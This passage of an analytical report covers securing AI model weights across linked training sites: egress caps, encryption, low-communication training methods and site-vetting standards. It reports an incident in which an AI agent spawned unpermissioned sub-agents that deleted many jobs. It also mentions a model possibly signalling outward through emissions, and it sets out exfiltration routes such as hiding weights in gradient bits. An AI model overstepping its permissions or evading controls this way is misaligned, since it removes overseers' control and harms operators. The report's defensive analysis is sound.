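The coding also has practical difficulties. The inner centre has to send each answer in pieces so that customers aren't kept waiting. Greenblatt's example bundles ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message, which at 0.1 bits per token contains only about 128 bits of text. The standard internet header is at least 320 bits long, so the developer would have to write a more compact protocol of its own.

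### Putting the cap out of the intruder's reach

An intruder who controls a server can switch off any limit that the server places on itself. Separate equipment therefore has to enforce the cap, and no one should be able to change its settings from inside the protected network. This is why RAND moved from software interfaces at SL3 to hardware at SL4. Anthropic calls its controls "network-level restrictions", a term that doesn't specify how much they depend on software that an intruder might reach.

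Redwood Research describes a possible strict version, in which the building has thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, electricity and data. The upload cables are too slow to carry the weights out quickly, even if all the monitoring fails. Splitters on the fibre send copies of the outgoing signal to several independent counters, some from unrelated manufacturers in case one supplier has hidden a backdoor in its chips. The counters have no internet connection, only a display for the guards to read.

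Counting bits is simple, so engineers can check such a device far more thoroughly than a firewall that must classify each file as suspicious or not. But the count has to include every way out of the site, which is why RAND adds up all the connections. A maintenance company's remote line to the cooling system would defeat the cap if nobody limited it. An intruder could also encode data in the timing of messages, which a bit counter would miss, though Greenblatt thought developers could keep this leakage negligible.

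Someone could also carry data out of the site in a pocket. Greenblatt proposed scanning everyone who leaves and having staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He thought it would be a major gain if thieves had to carry the data out physically.

The cap does not stop an intruder from running the model inside the building and sending out only its answers. Greenblatt considered this less harmful than losing the weights but still a serious danger. The developer can end this misuse by removing the intruder, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

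### Who responds to the alarm?

An egress cap only delays a thief unless it is so tight that stealing the weights would take longer than the model remains valuable. The delay is useful only if someone notices the theft. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for automated alerts when outgoing traffic jumps, connections stay open unusually long, or a model's output stops looking like human language. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

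A thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so nothing stops working to alert staff. The August 2026 risk report, as rud.is describes it, includes an incident that staff discovered because something was deleted. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An intruder who only copied files would have left no such trace. The incident did not involve weights or test the egress limits, and the monitoring covers the use of AI models.

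A 50-day delay may achieve little against a careful state attacker. RAND reports that capable groups often find software flaws years before anyone reports them, and break-ins through such flaws are harder to detect. A yearly limit like RAND's at SL4 is much more useful against such an attacker, because it does not depend on finding the intruder within weeks.

The delay can also help a developer who hasn't detected the thief. Redwood Research suggests regularly shuffling the network's internal units, which can be rearranged in many ways without changing what the model computes. A thief who collects the weights piece by piece over several weeks would then hold pieces that don't fit together, and would have to undo each shuffle or send out much more data. Shuffling gives little protection if the thief can store a complete copy inside the site, where later shuffles won't affect it, and send it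 out from there.

Someone must also have the authority to cut the connection. At a site that trains a model without other sites, this disrupts little, because the run can continue while the security team investigates. At a site that serves customers, it cuts them all off, so managers may hesitate over an alarm that could be false. The developer should therefore decide in advance who can disconnect the site and on what evidence.

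### Why RAND's experts disagreed

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limits on output. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and could be imposed without significantly harming legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming that work.

RAND does not give the experts' detailed reasons, but the calculations above suggest that the answer depends on the site. A research environment or a site that trains alone has little to send out, so a tight cap is realistic and gives strong protection. A popular public service sends out so much text that a cap at RAND's level would shut most of it down unless the text was compressed very well. A looser cap would still stop a criminal group from taking the weights in an afternoon, but a patient state could take them slowly. For a model that a developer has not yet released,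 the optimists have the better case.

The burden on researchers is harder to estimate. Engineers often download large logs or move data between systems to find out why something failed, and under a strict cap each transfer must either fit within the allowance or get an exception. When Anthropic introduced its controls in 2025, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security measures as remaining work. Exceptions can be very large, since a 1-terabyte transfer equals five days' allowance under a cap of 200 gigabytes a day, and 20 years' allowance under RAND's example for SL4.

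## What is left of the cap when sites must exchange training data in bulk?

The egress cap gives almost no protection on the links between training sites, because each site sends out updates as large as the weights every few seconds. The cap can still keep the weights from reaching the outside world if the developer applies it at a single boundary around all the sites.

### One link in a 10-gigawatt run

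Epoch AI describes a hypothetical training run in enough detail to measure the problem. The run's 23 sites are next to gas power plants in the eastern United States and connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Together they have about 3.7 million GPUs, which train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion weights.

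The number of synchronizations depends on the size of each batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but extra text adds little beyond the critical batch size. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI estimated this size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run. Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens by 1.1 billion gives about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.

At each update, the sites cut the gradient into 23 pieces and pass them around the ring in both directions. Each site adds its own numbers to a piece and hands it on. Once a piece is complete, the sites pass the total around until every site has it. The gradient is 144 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and every link carries 22/23 of it, about 138 terabytes, in each direction. The links run at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, so sending the data takes about 0.19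 seconds. The signal's travel time along the fibre adds 0.024 seconds.

Suppose the developer wanted to cap one of these links at one model's worth of data for the whole run. The table counts each synchronization as a full 144 terabytes.

| | Training traffic on one link, each way | Cap of one model size per run |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent in 100 days | 260 million terabytes | 144 terabytes |
| Average speed | 240 terabits per second | 133 megabits per second |
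| Time to send one copy of the weights at that speed | 4.8 seconds | 100 days |

The training traffic is 1.8 million times too large for the cap, a factor equal to the number of updates. If a run synchronizes *U* times and the cap lets out *a* times the model's size, the developer has to cut the traffic by a factor of *U*/*a*. Model size cancels out because the gradient grows with the weights. A larger model is easier to protect with a cap at a single site, but not on a training link.

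A smaller run has the same problem to a lesser degree. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of low-bandwidth training methods, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates. If its developer had trained it this way across several sites, each link would have carried data equal to the model's size about 235,000 times. With RAND's tenfold margin for compressed weights, the required reduction would be 2.35 million-fold for that run and 18 million-fold for Epoch AI's.

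Epoch AI chose a worst case, in which all the computing goes to pretraining and the sites exchange data at every step. It expected real developers to use much of such a cluster for tasks that need less communication.

### Protecting a link that carries more than the weights

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says its cap assumes that the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and it calls for other controls where they are not. On Epoch AI's link, the traffic is 1.8 million times the size of the weights, so its volume can no longer be used to tell training from theft. The remaining controls are encryption, fixed destinations and traffic monitoring.

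Encryption protects the data from people who tap the fibre or equipment along the route. Someone who had stolen one checkpoint could use the gradients to keep it up to date, as the shadow cluster described earlier does.

The volume makes encryption a large engineering job. The SL5 draft's two encryption devices from different suppliers must also be validated under the US government standard FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 or higher. If each device can handle one 800-gigabit channel, the size Epoch AI assumed, a link's 7,500 channels would each need two devices at each end. That makes 30,000 devices per link and 690,000 around the ring. Epoch AI's estimate of $410 million for the network covers fibre and switches but no encryption devices. Faster devices would reduce the number, but a developer would still have to buy, check and maintain a great many. The draft also leaves open whether several encryption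 devices in series can secure a long link against the strongest states.

Encryption does not protect against an intruder already inside a site, because the equipment would encrypt stolen weights along with everything else. The link is also idle for most of the 4.8 seconds between synchronizations, long enough to send about 25 more copies of the model at full speed.

Fixed destinations limit what the intruder gains from this. If the equipment at each end accepts traffic only from the training machines at the other end and forwards it nowhere else, the intruder can send the weights only to a site that already has them, which helps only if that site is easier to get the weights out of.

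Monitoring looks promising at first, because training sends the same amount of data to the same neighbours at regular intervals. A counter could therefore compare the traffic with the exact amount the algorithm needs. Epoch AI expected at most about one packet to need resending per synchronization, so random errors would hide little extra traffic.

But an intruder who controls the training software could hide the weights in the gradient without adding any traffic. Each number in the gradient takes up 16 bits, and changing the last bit barely affects the number's value. The intruder could replace that bit with a bit of the weights and send a complete copy in 16 synchronizations, or about 77 seconds. The slight noise this adds to the gradient might go unnoticed. To catch the theft, a monitor would have to examine the numbers before encryption, at hundreds of terabits per second, and would become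 one more system where someone could read the updates. This makes monitoring the weakest of the three controls and fixed destinations the most important.

### One boundary around all the sites

The developer can still cap the connections from each site to the outside world. Training data comes in over these connections, but the gradients never have to pass through them. The outgoing traffic is mostly logs and test results, as at a site that trains alone.

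The caps only work if the developer limits their total across all sites. Each site holds the complete weights, so a thief with access to several sites can take a different part from each. If all 23 sites had their own cap of 133 megabits per second, a thief could send a twenty-third of the weights out of each and finish in 4.3 days instead of 100. If a tenth of the data were enough, the theft would take about ten hours. To keep the total at one model size per 100 days, the developer would have to cap each site at about 5.8 megabits per second.

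If even one site has no cap, the caps at the other sites don't protect the weights, because a thief can send the weights out through the uncapped site. An ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second connection there could carry out all 144 terabytes in 3.2 hours.

RAND's SL4 example limits the yearly total to 5 percent of the weights' size, which would allow the whole run 7.2 terabytes a year. Shared equally, that is about 860 megabytes a day for each site, which is tight for a site with more than 100,000 GPUs if engineers want to read detailed logs elsewhere. The developer could instead give the whole allowance to one site. The others would send their logs to it over the training links and have no other outgoing data connection. The developer would then have only one exit to measure and guard, but a fault there would cut off every site's logs.

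The SL5 draft proposes a bandwidth limit around each weight enclave, inside a single facility, so it conflicts with training across sites. A boundary around all 23 sites permits the training traffic, but it encloses 3.7 million GPUs and everyone who works near them.

### Training that communicates less

A developer could also try to shrink the training traffic until a cap fits again. Most of the recent progress in this direction builds on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, a method that Google researchers published in 2023. It replaces the exchange at every step with occasional rounds:

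1. Every site starts the round with the same weights, *w*.
2. Site *m* trains alone on its own text for *H* steps and ends up with slightly different weights, *w*ₘ.
3. Each site computes its total change, Δₘ = *w* − *w*ₘ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them to get Δ.
5. Each site applies Δ to *w* as if it were an ordinary gradient, and the next round starts from the shared result.

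If the sites simply subtracted Δ from *w*, they would get the average of their separate weights. The method works much better when the last step also uses momentum, which keeps some of the direction of earlier rounds.

One exchange now replaces *H* exchanges, so traffic falls by a factor of *H*, but the sites' models drift apart during the round. The DiLoCo researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also reports that such methods have cut traffic by at most a factor of about 500.

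The efficiency loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that a run with eight participants needed 1.5 times as much computing as a run with one to reach the same quality. If this pattern continued, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much.

#### Sending fewer and smaller numbers

Developers can also compress each exchange by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, sending only the largest changes, or both. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 successor, rounds to four bits and sends the model in fragments at different times, so that training continues during the exchange. Epoch AI estimates the total saving at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

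*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this type. Volunteers, each with at least eight GPUs, jointly trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, synchronizing every 30 steps. For each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 to send every change at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant stored most of what it had not sent and added it to the next round, so a small change that kept the same direction would eventually be sent.

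The finished model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023, on several tests and somewhat worse on others. It scored 67.1 percent against Llama's 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 percent against 84.3 on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two models used different training data, but it shows that heavy compression does not necessarily ruin a model of this size.

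The next table applies the published savings to Epoch AI's 1.8 million synchronizations. Its baseline is 16 bits per weight, so Covenant's saving is 30 × 73, or about 2,200-fold.

| Method or run | Size of model | Reduction in traffic | Model sizes still sent over 1.8 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 100 steps per round, 8-bit numbers | 10 billion | 200-fold | 9,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 236-fold | 7,600 |
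| DiLoCo, 500 steps per round | 16 billion or fewer | Up to 500-fold | 3,600 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 2,200-fold | 820 |
| Needed for a cap of one model size | 72 trillion | 1.8 million-fold | 1 |

Even with Covenant's saving, the traffic would be 820 times the size of the model. A cap that allowed it would be about 109 gigabits per second, and a thief who used the full cap could take the weights in less than three hours. The largest model in the table is a thousand times smaller than Epoch AI's, so the comparison assumes the method would work equally well at an untested scale.

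Covenant's run had the same problem on a smaller scale. Each upload was about 2 gigabytes. The token count and the average of 16.9 participants per round imply roughly 5,500 rounds. A participant who stayed for the whole run would therefore have uploaded about 11 terabytes, or 75 times the size of the weights (144 gigabytes).

Still, compression helps the defender more than the thief. Updates tolerate far more compression than weights do, because participants can send what they left out in a later round, whereas a thief has to get a working model out of the compressed copy. Even RAND's cautious margin assumes that a thief can compress the weights only tenfold. Methods like Covenant's therefore narrow the gap, but by only about three of the six orders of magnitude needed.

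#### How rarely would the sites have to meet?

In theory, combining Covenant's compression with far longer rounds would close the rest of the gap. Each exchange would transfer 1/73 of the model's size, so a cap of one model size would permit 73 exchanges over the run, or one every 33 hours. Each site would train alone for about 24,600 steps between exchanges. With RAND's tenfold margin, the sites could exchange updates only seven times, about two weeks apart.

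*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) provides a formula that can suggest how much computing is lost when sites train alone. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, built a simulator to find out whether developers could hide large training runs on many small clusters. In the simulator, training alone for *H* steps leaves a fraction 1 − *α* log₁₀(*H*) of the computing useful, where *α* is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. At 24,600 steps, the useful fraction is 0.78, a loss of only 22 percent.

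That would be a small sacrifice to protect the weights, but the formula is unreliable for rounds this long. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 participants, and 24,600 steps is almost 50 times the longest round in the table above. The sites' models might drift so far apart that averaging them would produce a poor model. A developer could learn a lot by training a medium-sized model with rounds of several thousand steps.

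Rahman's simulator also shows how quickly the cost of training rises as the bandwidth between sites falls. It calculates the cheapest hardware for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated total for GPT-4, when no cluster may exceed the computing power of 16 H100 GPUs.

| Connection of each cluster | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $30.7 million |
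| 30 megabits per second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion |

At 100 megabits per second, the best choice was a model with 160 billion weights, which a thief could send over a single such connection in about seven hours. At 10 megabits, the hardware cost about 90 times as much, and a thief could still send out the chosen model's weights in under six days. A frontier developer would lose less to narrow links than these figures suggest, because it would have a few large sites instead of hundreds or thousands of small ones. Even so, narrowing the links makes training very expensive well before it makes theft slow.

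Developers also have little commercial reason to save bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated that its 6-petabit network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centres. Methods that save bandwidth at the expense of quality appeal to people who rely on the public internet. Kryś and colleagues use the term decentralised training for cases where a community supplies the computers and no one is in charge, and distinguish it from distributed training by a single developer. A developer with private fibre would adopt the most extreme of these methods mainly for security.

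#### Cutting off a site without stopping the run

Low-communication training may help security more by making sites easier to disconnect. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each group of chips trains at its own pace. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are available, combines them, and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others continue. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight such groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that adjusts to the number of working chips. Models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way.

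Google's researchers designed this to survive hardware failures, but it would be equally useful in a break-in. A developer could cut off a suspicious site while the others kept training, so a false alarm would disrupt training much less. Security staff should therefore be quicker to cut off a site.

However, the method has drawbacks for secrecy. In the tested version, the sites send pieces of the weights rather than gradients. Every site sends one of 24 pieces at each step, so a complete copy of its weights leaves every 24 steps, which would take less than two minutes in Epoch AI's run. Someone who broke the encryption would not need a stolen checkpoint to start from. The central program also keeps a copy of the whole model on ordinary servers, which adds another system to protect.

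Published bandwidth savings can also overstate the reduction in total data sent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical survey, reports that a 12-billion-weight model was trained this way across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with 236 times less bandwidth. But sending one piece of 24 at each step cuts the total volume only 24-fold if the numbers have the same precision. The rest of the saving probably comes from spreading the traffic evenly instead of sending it in bursts. This allows a slower link, but a cap on the total would have to let through just as much data.

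### MIRI's test of limits between groups of chips

MIRI has also studied bandwidth limits as a way to check that a cluster only runs existing models, which inspectors would need to do if governments ever agreed to restrict the training of new ones. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small prototype, built under the supervision of a MIRI researcher, that measures the traffic between groups of chips and raises an alert when there is too much.

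The idea relies on the same contrast as an egress cap. Copies of a model must keep exchanging gradients during training, but they don't need to communicate with one another when answering questions. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a group of chips needs to send and receive about 100 gigabytes per second to train and about 1 megabyte per second to answer questions.

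In a test on two machines with two GPUs each, training a model with 8 billion weights produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the machines. Answering questions in text produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second.

A later attempt to get around the limit used DiLoCo with 500 steps per round. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which easily triggered the alert. A fixed limit of 1 megabyte per second would have made the training too slow to be practical.

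This success is bad news for a developer who trains across sites, because it confirms that a limit at this level blocks training even when the sites communicate 100 times less. The limit is also not especially strict by the standards of weight protection. At one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, sending out Epoch AI's 144 terabytes would take more than four years, but sending out a 1-terabyte model would take only 12 days. With RAND's margin, a thief could take the smaller model in little more than a day.

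Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their test was small. The software runs on the developer's own machines, so a dishonest developer could falsify the readings, and it takes a sample only every 15 seconds. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit and needs an exception. That exception is the dangerous part for weight security because it allows a transfer as large as the whole model. Limiting it to incoming data would be much safer.

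Rahman is more pessimistic about using bandwidth to detect training. He estimates that a hidden run could manage with less than 40 megabits (5 megabytes) per second per cluster, and that its operators could disguise the traffic by varying its speed and inserting pauses. That ceiling is only five times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit. The two results are compatible because Rahman considers secret clusters on household internet connections, where no one can impose a cap, while the prototype assumes that the inspector can see every cable. A developer guarding its own weights can put a counter on every link, as the prototype's inspector can, but it also wants the training to succeed.

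### Reinforcement learning sends out weights and gets back text

The prototype did not cover reinforcement learning, where the prospects for a cap are much better. In this later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the work is writing the attempts, which is inference. A developer can therefore calculate the weight updates at one site and generate the attempts at others.

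After every update, each writing site must receive a full copy of the new weights, or at least the changes. It sends back mostly text. In the asynchronous form of the method, sites can keep writing with weights that are two to five updates old while the next version is on its way.

The largest run of this kind in Epoch AI's review is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines in different places generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. The developers discarded groups of attempts that contained no useful signal. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those calculating the updates.

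The text is tiny compared with gradients. Suppose one of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical setup, with about 160,000 GPUs, only generates text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per GPU as a high estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and count two bytes per token. Epoch AI's model uses about 130 times as many weights to process a token, so it would generate text about 130 times more slowly, at some 77 tokens per second per GPU. The site would then produce about 25 megabytes of text per second, or 215 terabytes in 100 days.

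That is only 1.5 times the size of the weights, compared with 1.8 million times for a pretraining link. If the site could compress its text to about one bit per token, as a small test for Redwood Research did with weaker models, the total would fall to about a tenth of the weights' size. Under a cap at that level, sending out a complete copy would take almost three years. The calculation leaves out other data that the training site may use, such as the probability the model gave to each token. Including it could make the total several times larger.

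The wide connection now runs only one way. It could use data diodes, as in RAND's design for serving facilities, while the text returns through a narrow, capped channel. An intruder at the writing site would have the complete weights but only a slow way to get them out. An intruder at the site that calculates the updates could still send weights down the wide connection, but only to places that already have them.

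Developers can also shrink the outgoing traffic. They sometimes use a technique called LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added numbers, so after the first copy they need to send only those. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a method for runs in which several sites calculate updates. In each round, each site selects some of the changes and compresses them, rather than sending four bytes for every weight. The paper tested this on a model with 7 billion weights. These savings reduce the load on the network, but they matter less for the cap because the outgoing weights already travel by the one-way route.

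How much a developer gains depends on whether one site can calculate all the updates. If computing were divided as in INTELLECT-2, a fifth of it would go to updates. In a 10-gigawatt cluster that is 2 gigawatts, while the largest of Epoch AI's 23 sites has about 800 megawatts. At least three sites would have to share the updates and would therefore still have to exchange gradients. Pretraining, which comes first, would involve all 23 sites.

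## What would a common security baseline for all sites require?

A common security baseline would need to cover every place that holds the weights, including rented buildings, and let the developer remove a site that stops meeting it. No published standard does this for linked sites. The most detailed proposal, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sets strict rules for each facility, but a developer would have to add a procedure for admitting sites, checking them and cutting them off during a run.

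### What the existing standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the security standards that companies use most. They include NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls for US government systems, and ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which companies use to show customers they are careful about security. The foundation concluded that these standards work well for ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training.

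The standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, so an auditor could approve a company without asking where its checkpoints are. Ordinary rules treat backups as a safeguard against loss, but a checkpoint, which looks like a backup, is also a portable copy of the model. Security teams also lack common terms for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, and when responding to an incident they may hesitate to isolate machines because idle time is expensive. Few standards outside classified settings cover the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a spy with a receiver nearby might use.

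Developers must therefore either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess. The Foundation recommends starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and adding an "overlay", which adapts a general catalogue of controls to a particular use.

Some general frameworks now mention model weights. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, has 247 control objectives, including 13 on model security that cover weight protection, among other topics. This narrows the gap in definitions, but a developer would still have to work out what the controls mean for a fourth site.

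The Foundation limited its analysis to data centres with one owner and one tenant, and its summary does not mention links between sites. A training run that includes a rented building falls outside that scope on both counts.

NIST has come closer with a draft numbered SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which lists training across several data centres as a threat in its own right. The draft warns that connecting sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic or insert themselves between two sites. Even dedicated fibre, which a developer might not call public, crosses land and passes through equipment rooms that other people control.

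Guo and Tomlinson don't suggest a remedy specifically for linked sites. Their most useful suggestion is "zero trust", which means that every user, device and program must keep proving its identity, even inside the network. Applied between sites, it would make it harder for an intruder to move from one to another. They also mention limiting the rate at which data can enter and leave high-security data centres, but don't say how to reconcile this with the gradient traffic between sites.

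The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. A new site adds the most people and the most variation in those areas.

NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. It does not appear to have issued a new version since, as none of the five latest announcements listed on its computer-security site on 16 November concerned the document. The agency is also preparing a series of overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), the series should be final in 2027 if resources allow, which is too late for a developer choosing sites now.

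### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has already written an overlay of this kind, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It published the standard in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. The June edition is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls in ten groups.

The overlay sets requirements that SP 800-53 leaves open. One control, for example, limits unescorted access to people with suitable authorization and lets each organization define "suitable". The Task Force keeps NIST's wording and specifies its own highest grade of vetting. An organization that already follows the catalogue can therefore see exactly what it would have to change.

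The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. It relies on existing high-security baselines for most other controls, and a later edition will set out how they fit together, so a site that met all 43 controls would still not be at SL5. The draft also lets each organization choose many values, including how often to test whether data can leak out, so two developers could both comply and have quite different protection.

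#### Buildings

The construction rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for handling the most sensitive classified information. The Task Force applies them to Red Zones, its term for areas with a network path to protected weights or secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

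The building needs shielding against escaping radio signals, and the racks that process protected weights need their own shielded enclosures. These enclosures must weaken signals by 100 decibels, so one ten-billionth of the power gets through. The draft calls for the extra layer because a hostile state could read information from the emissions, and an advanced model might deliberately vary them to communicate with the outside.

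Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A running training hall is closer to the first case, since nobody can lock up weights while thousands of chips are using them. In practice, a five-minute response requires guards on site, which may be a problem in a shared building where the landlord's security firm covers several properties.

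#### Staff

The draft sorts all positions into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close they are to the weights.

| Grade | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record and account checks |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel; vetting includes interviews with the person and with references |
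| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights: closest monitoring, special handling rules, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. RAND recommended screening every six months for anyone with access to weights, although the draft's continuous monitoring makes up some of the difference. Everyone also completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. A developer that vets the staff of many sites would have to protect its collection of these forms, which would be a new target for attackers. Attackers have already stolen SF-86 forms from the Office of Personnel Management.

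When a private company vets staff, it can only consult sources that the law lets it use. The Task Force admits that this may not be enough against a hostile state and asks whether governments would have to take part. The question becomes more pressing with each added site, because every site needs its own locally recruited crew. The draft partly compensates by requiring two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

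#### Links

The draft requires the two encryption devices from different suppliers described earlier on each connection between facilities, an arrangement it takes from the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two". The NSA certifies stronger devices, known as Type 1, but only governments and their contractors can get them. A commercial developer would need government cooperation to protect its links to that standard.

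The draft also requires traffic from weight enclaves that leaves the protected area to run through a protected distribution system of hardened conduits and alarmed lines, even if it is already encrypted. That is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly imaginable over the 1,000 km between Atlanta and Wisconsin. Because the draft confines each enclave to one facility, it rules out today's form of multi-site training. Most of its other controls could still serve as entry requirements for a group of linked sites.

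### How would a site get in, and how would it get thrown out?

A multi-site baseline needs a procedure as well as a list of controls, because a site can change after it passes inspection. A training run lasts for months, during which technicians replace parts, landlords change contractors and engineers add storage. The procedure below combines parts of the SL5 draft and RAND's benchmarks with some steps that follow from the earlier sections.

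#### A register of every copy

The developer first needs to know where the weights are. A register can list each place where copies may exist and the maximum number allowed there. Listing each copy separately would be impractical, since the four-site example had 268 copies and software replaced many of them every few minutes. Listing places would take 13 entries in that example: accelerator memory, main memory and a shared file system at each site, plus the object store. Each entry would also name the building's owner, the people responsible and the encryption key in use.

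Software can then search storage systems for files with the size or format of a checkpoint and compare the results with the register. A checkpoint in a place not listed in the register is a violation even if nobody has stolen it. The 13 entries can also serve as the layout that executives approve in advance under RAND's SL3 rules.

#### Inspection before the weights arrive

A new site should receive no weights until it has passed an inspection. Until then, engineers can test the machines with a dummy model of the same size, so the inspection need not delay the rest of the setup.

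Attestation can check the firmware and software of every machine. Physical inspection is slower, and the SL5 draft allows testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance. Sampling is better at finding widespread mistakes than a few altered machines. Suppose a site has 3,125 servers and inspectors open 300 at random. If one server in a hundred has the wrong part, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If an attacker has altered just three servers, the chance is only about 26 percent. Inspectors should therefore choose some machines deliberately, such as those that control others or that arrived by an unusual route.

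Someone also has to sign the approval, and the draft gives this authority to the developer's chief security officer or the site's security manager. Both work for a company that wants the site running, and the security manager would be judging their own work. An inspector from another site or from outside the company would be a better choice.

#### Duties in the contracts

A developer cannot inspect parts of a leased site that its lease doesn't give it access to. The draft calls for contracts to state the security requirements, and for the main contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. It also asks the developer to look at its suppliers' suppliers.

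A lease for a training site would need to give the developer the right to inspect without notice and to veto new firms entering the server hall, and it would need to set a deadline for reporting incidents. It should also let the developer stop paying if the landlord fails an agreed control, which would give the landlord a larger financial stake in the site's security.

#### Checks for drift

Sites drift from their approved state without anyone intending it. At the failure rate in AWS's example, 0.1 percent of machines a day, technicians would repair about one server in ten during a 100-day run. Each repaired machine should have to attest again before it receives any keys.

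More frequent checks shorten the time a fault can go unnoticed. If faults appear at random times, they go undetected for about 15 days on average with monthly inspections and 30 minutes with hourly ones. Guo and Tomlinson criticize audits that rely on snapshots and recommend automated logging, which works well for software. Logging is less effective at catching a propped-open door or an escort who has stopped paying attention, so RAND's hourly patrols and monthly searches for devices remain necessary.

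#### Separate keys for each site

If all sites share one key, the developer cannot expel a site without changing the key everywhere. The developer should instead encrypt each checkpoint once with its own random key, and encrypt a separate copy of that key for each authorized site. To remove a site, the developer deletes that site's copy and does not make one for it at the next checkpoint.

The master keys should be kept on a key server outside the training sites, as in confidential computing. This limits what a landlord or a thief with a stolen disk can do, but it does not protect a checkpoint that the site has already decrypted. The key server also becomes another shared system whose failure exposes every site, so two people should have to approve any change to it.

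#### The power to disconnect

The last step needs a named person who can cut off a site at any hour, under rules agreed before the run. A site still has the weights after its inter-site link is cut, so staff must also cancel its keys and switch off the machines to clear their memory, then secure or erase the disks.

The training software has to tolerate losing a site, so the developer should practise by disconnecting each site once before the run begins. An untested disconnection procedure may stop the whole run, and managers who suspect this will be slow to use it.

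### A rented site fails on day 60

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days at four equal sites, three of its own and one rented. Each has 25,000 GPUs, and each GPU costs $2 an hour whether or not it is working, so a site costs $1.2 million a day. All figures in this example are invented.

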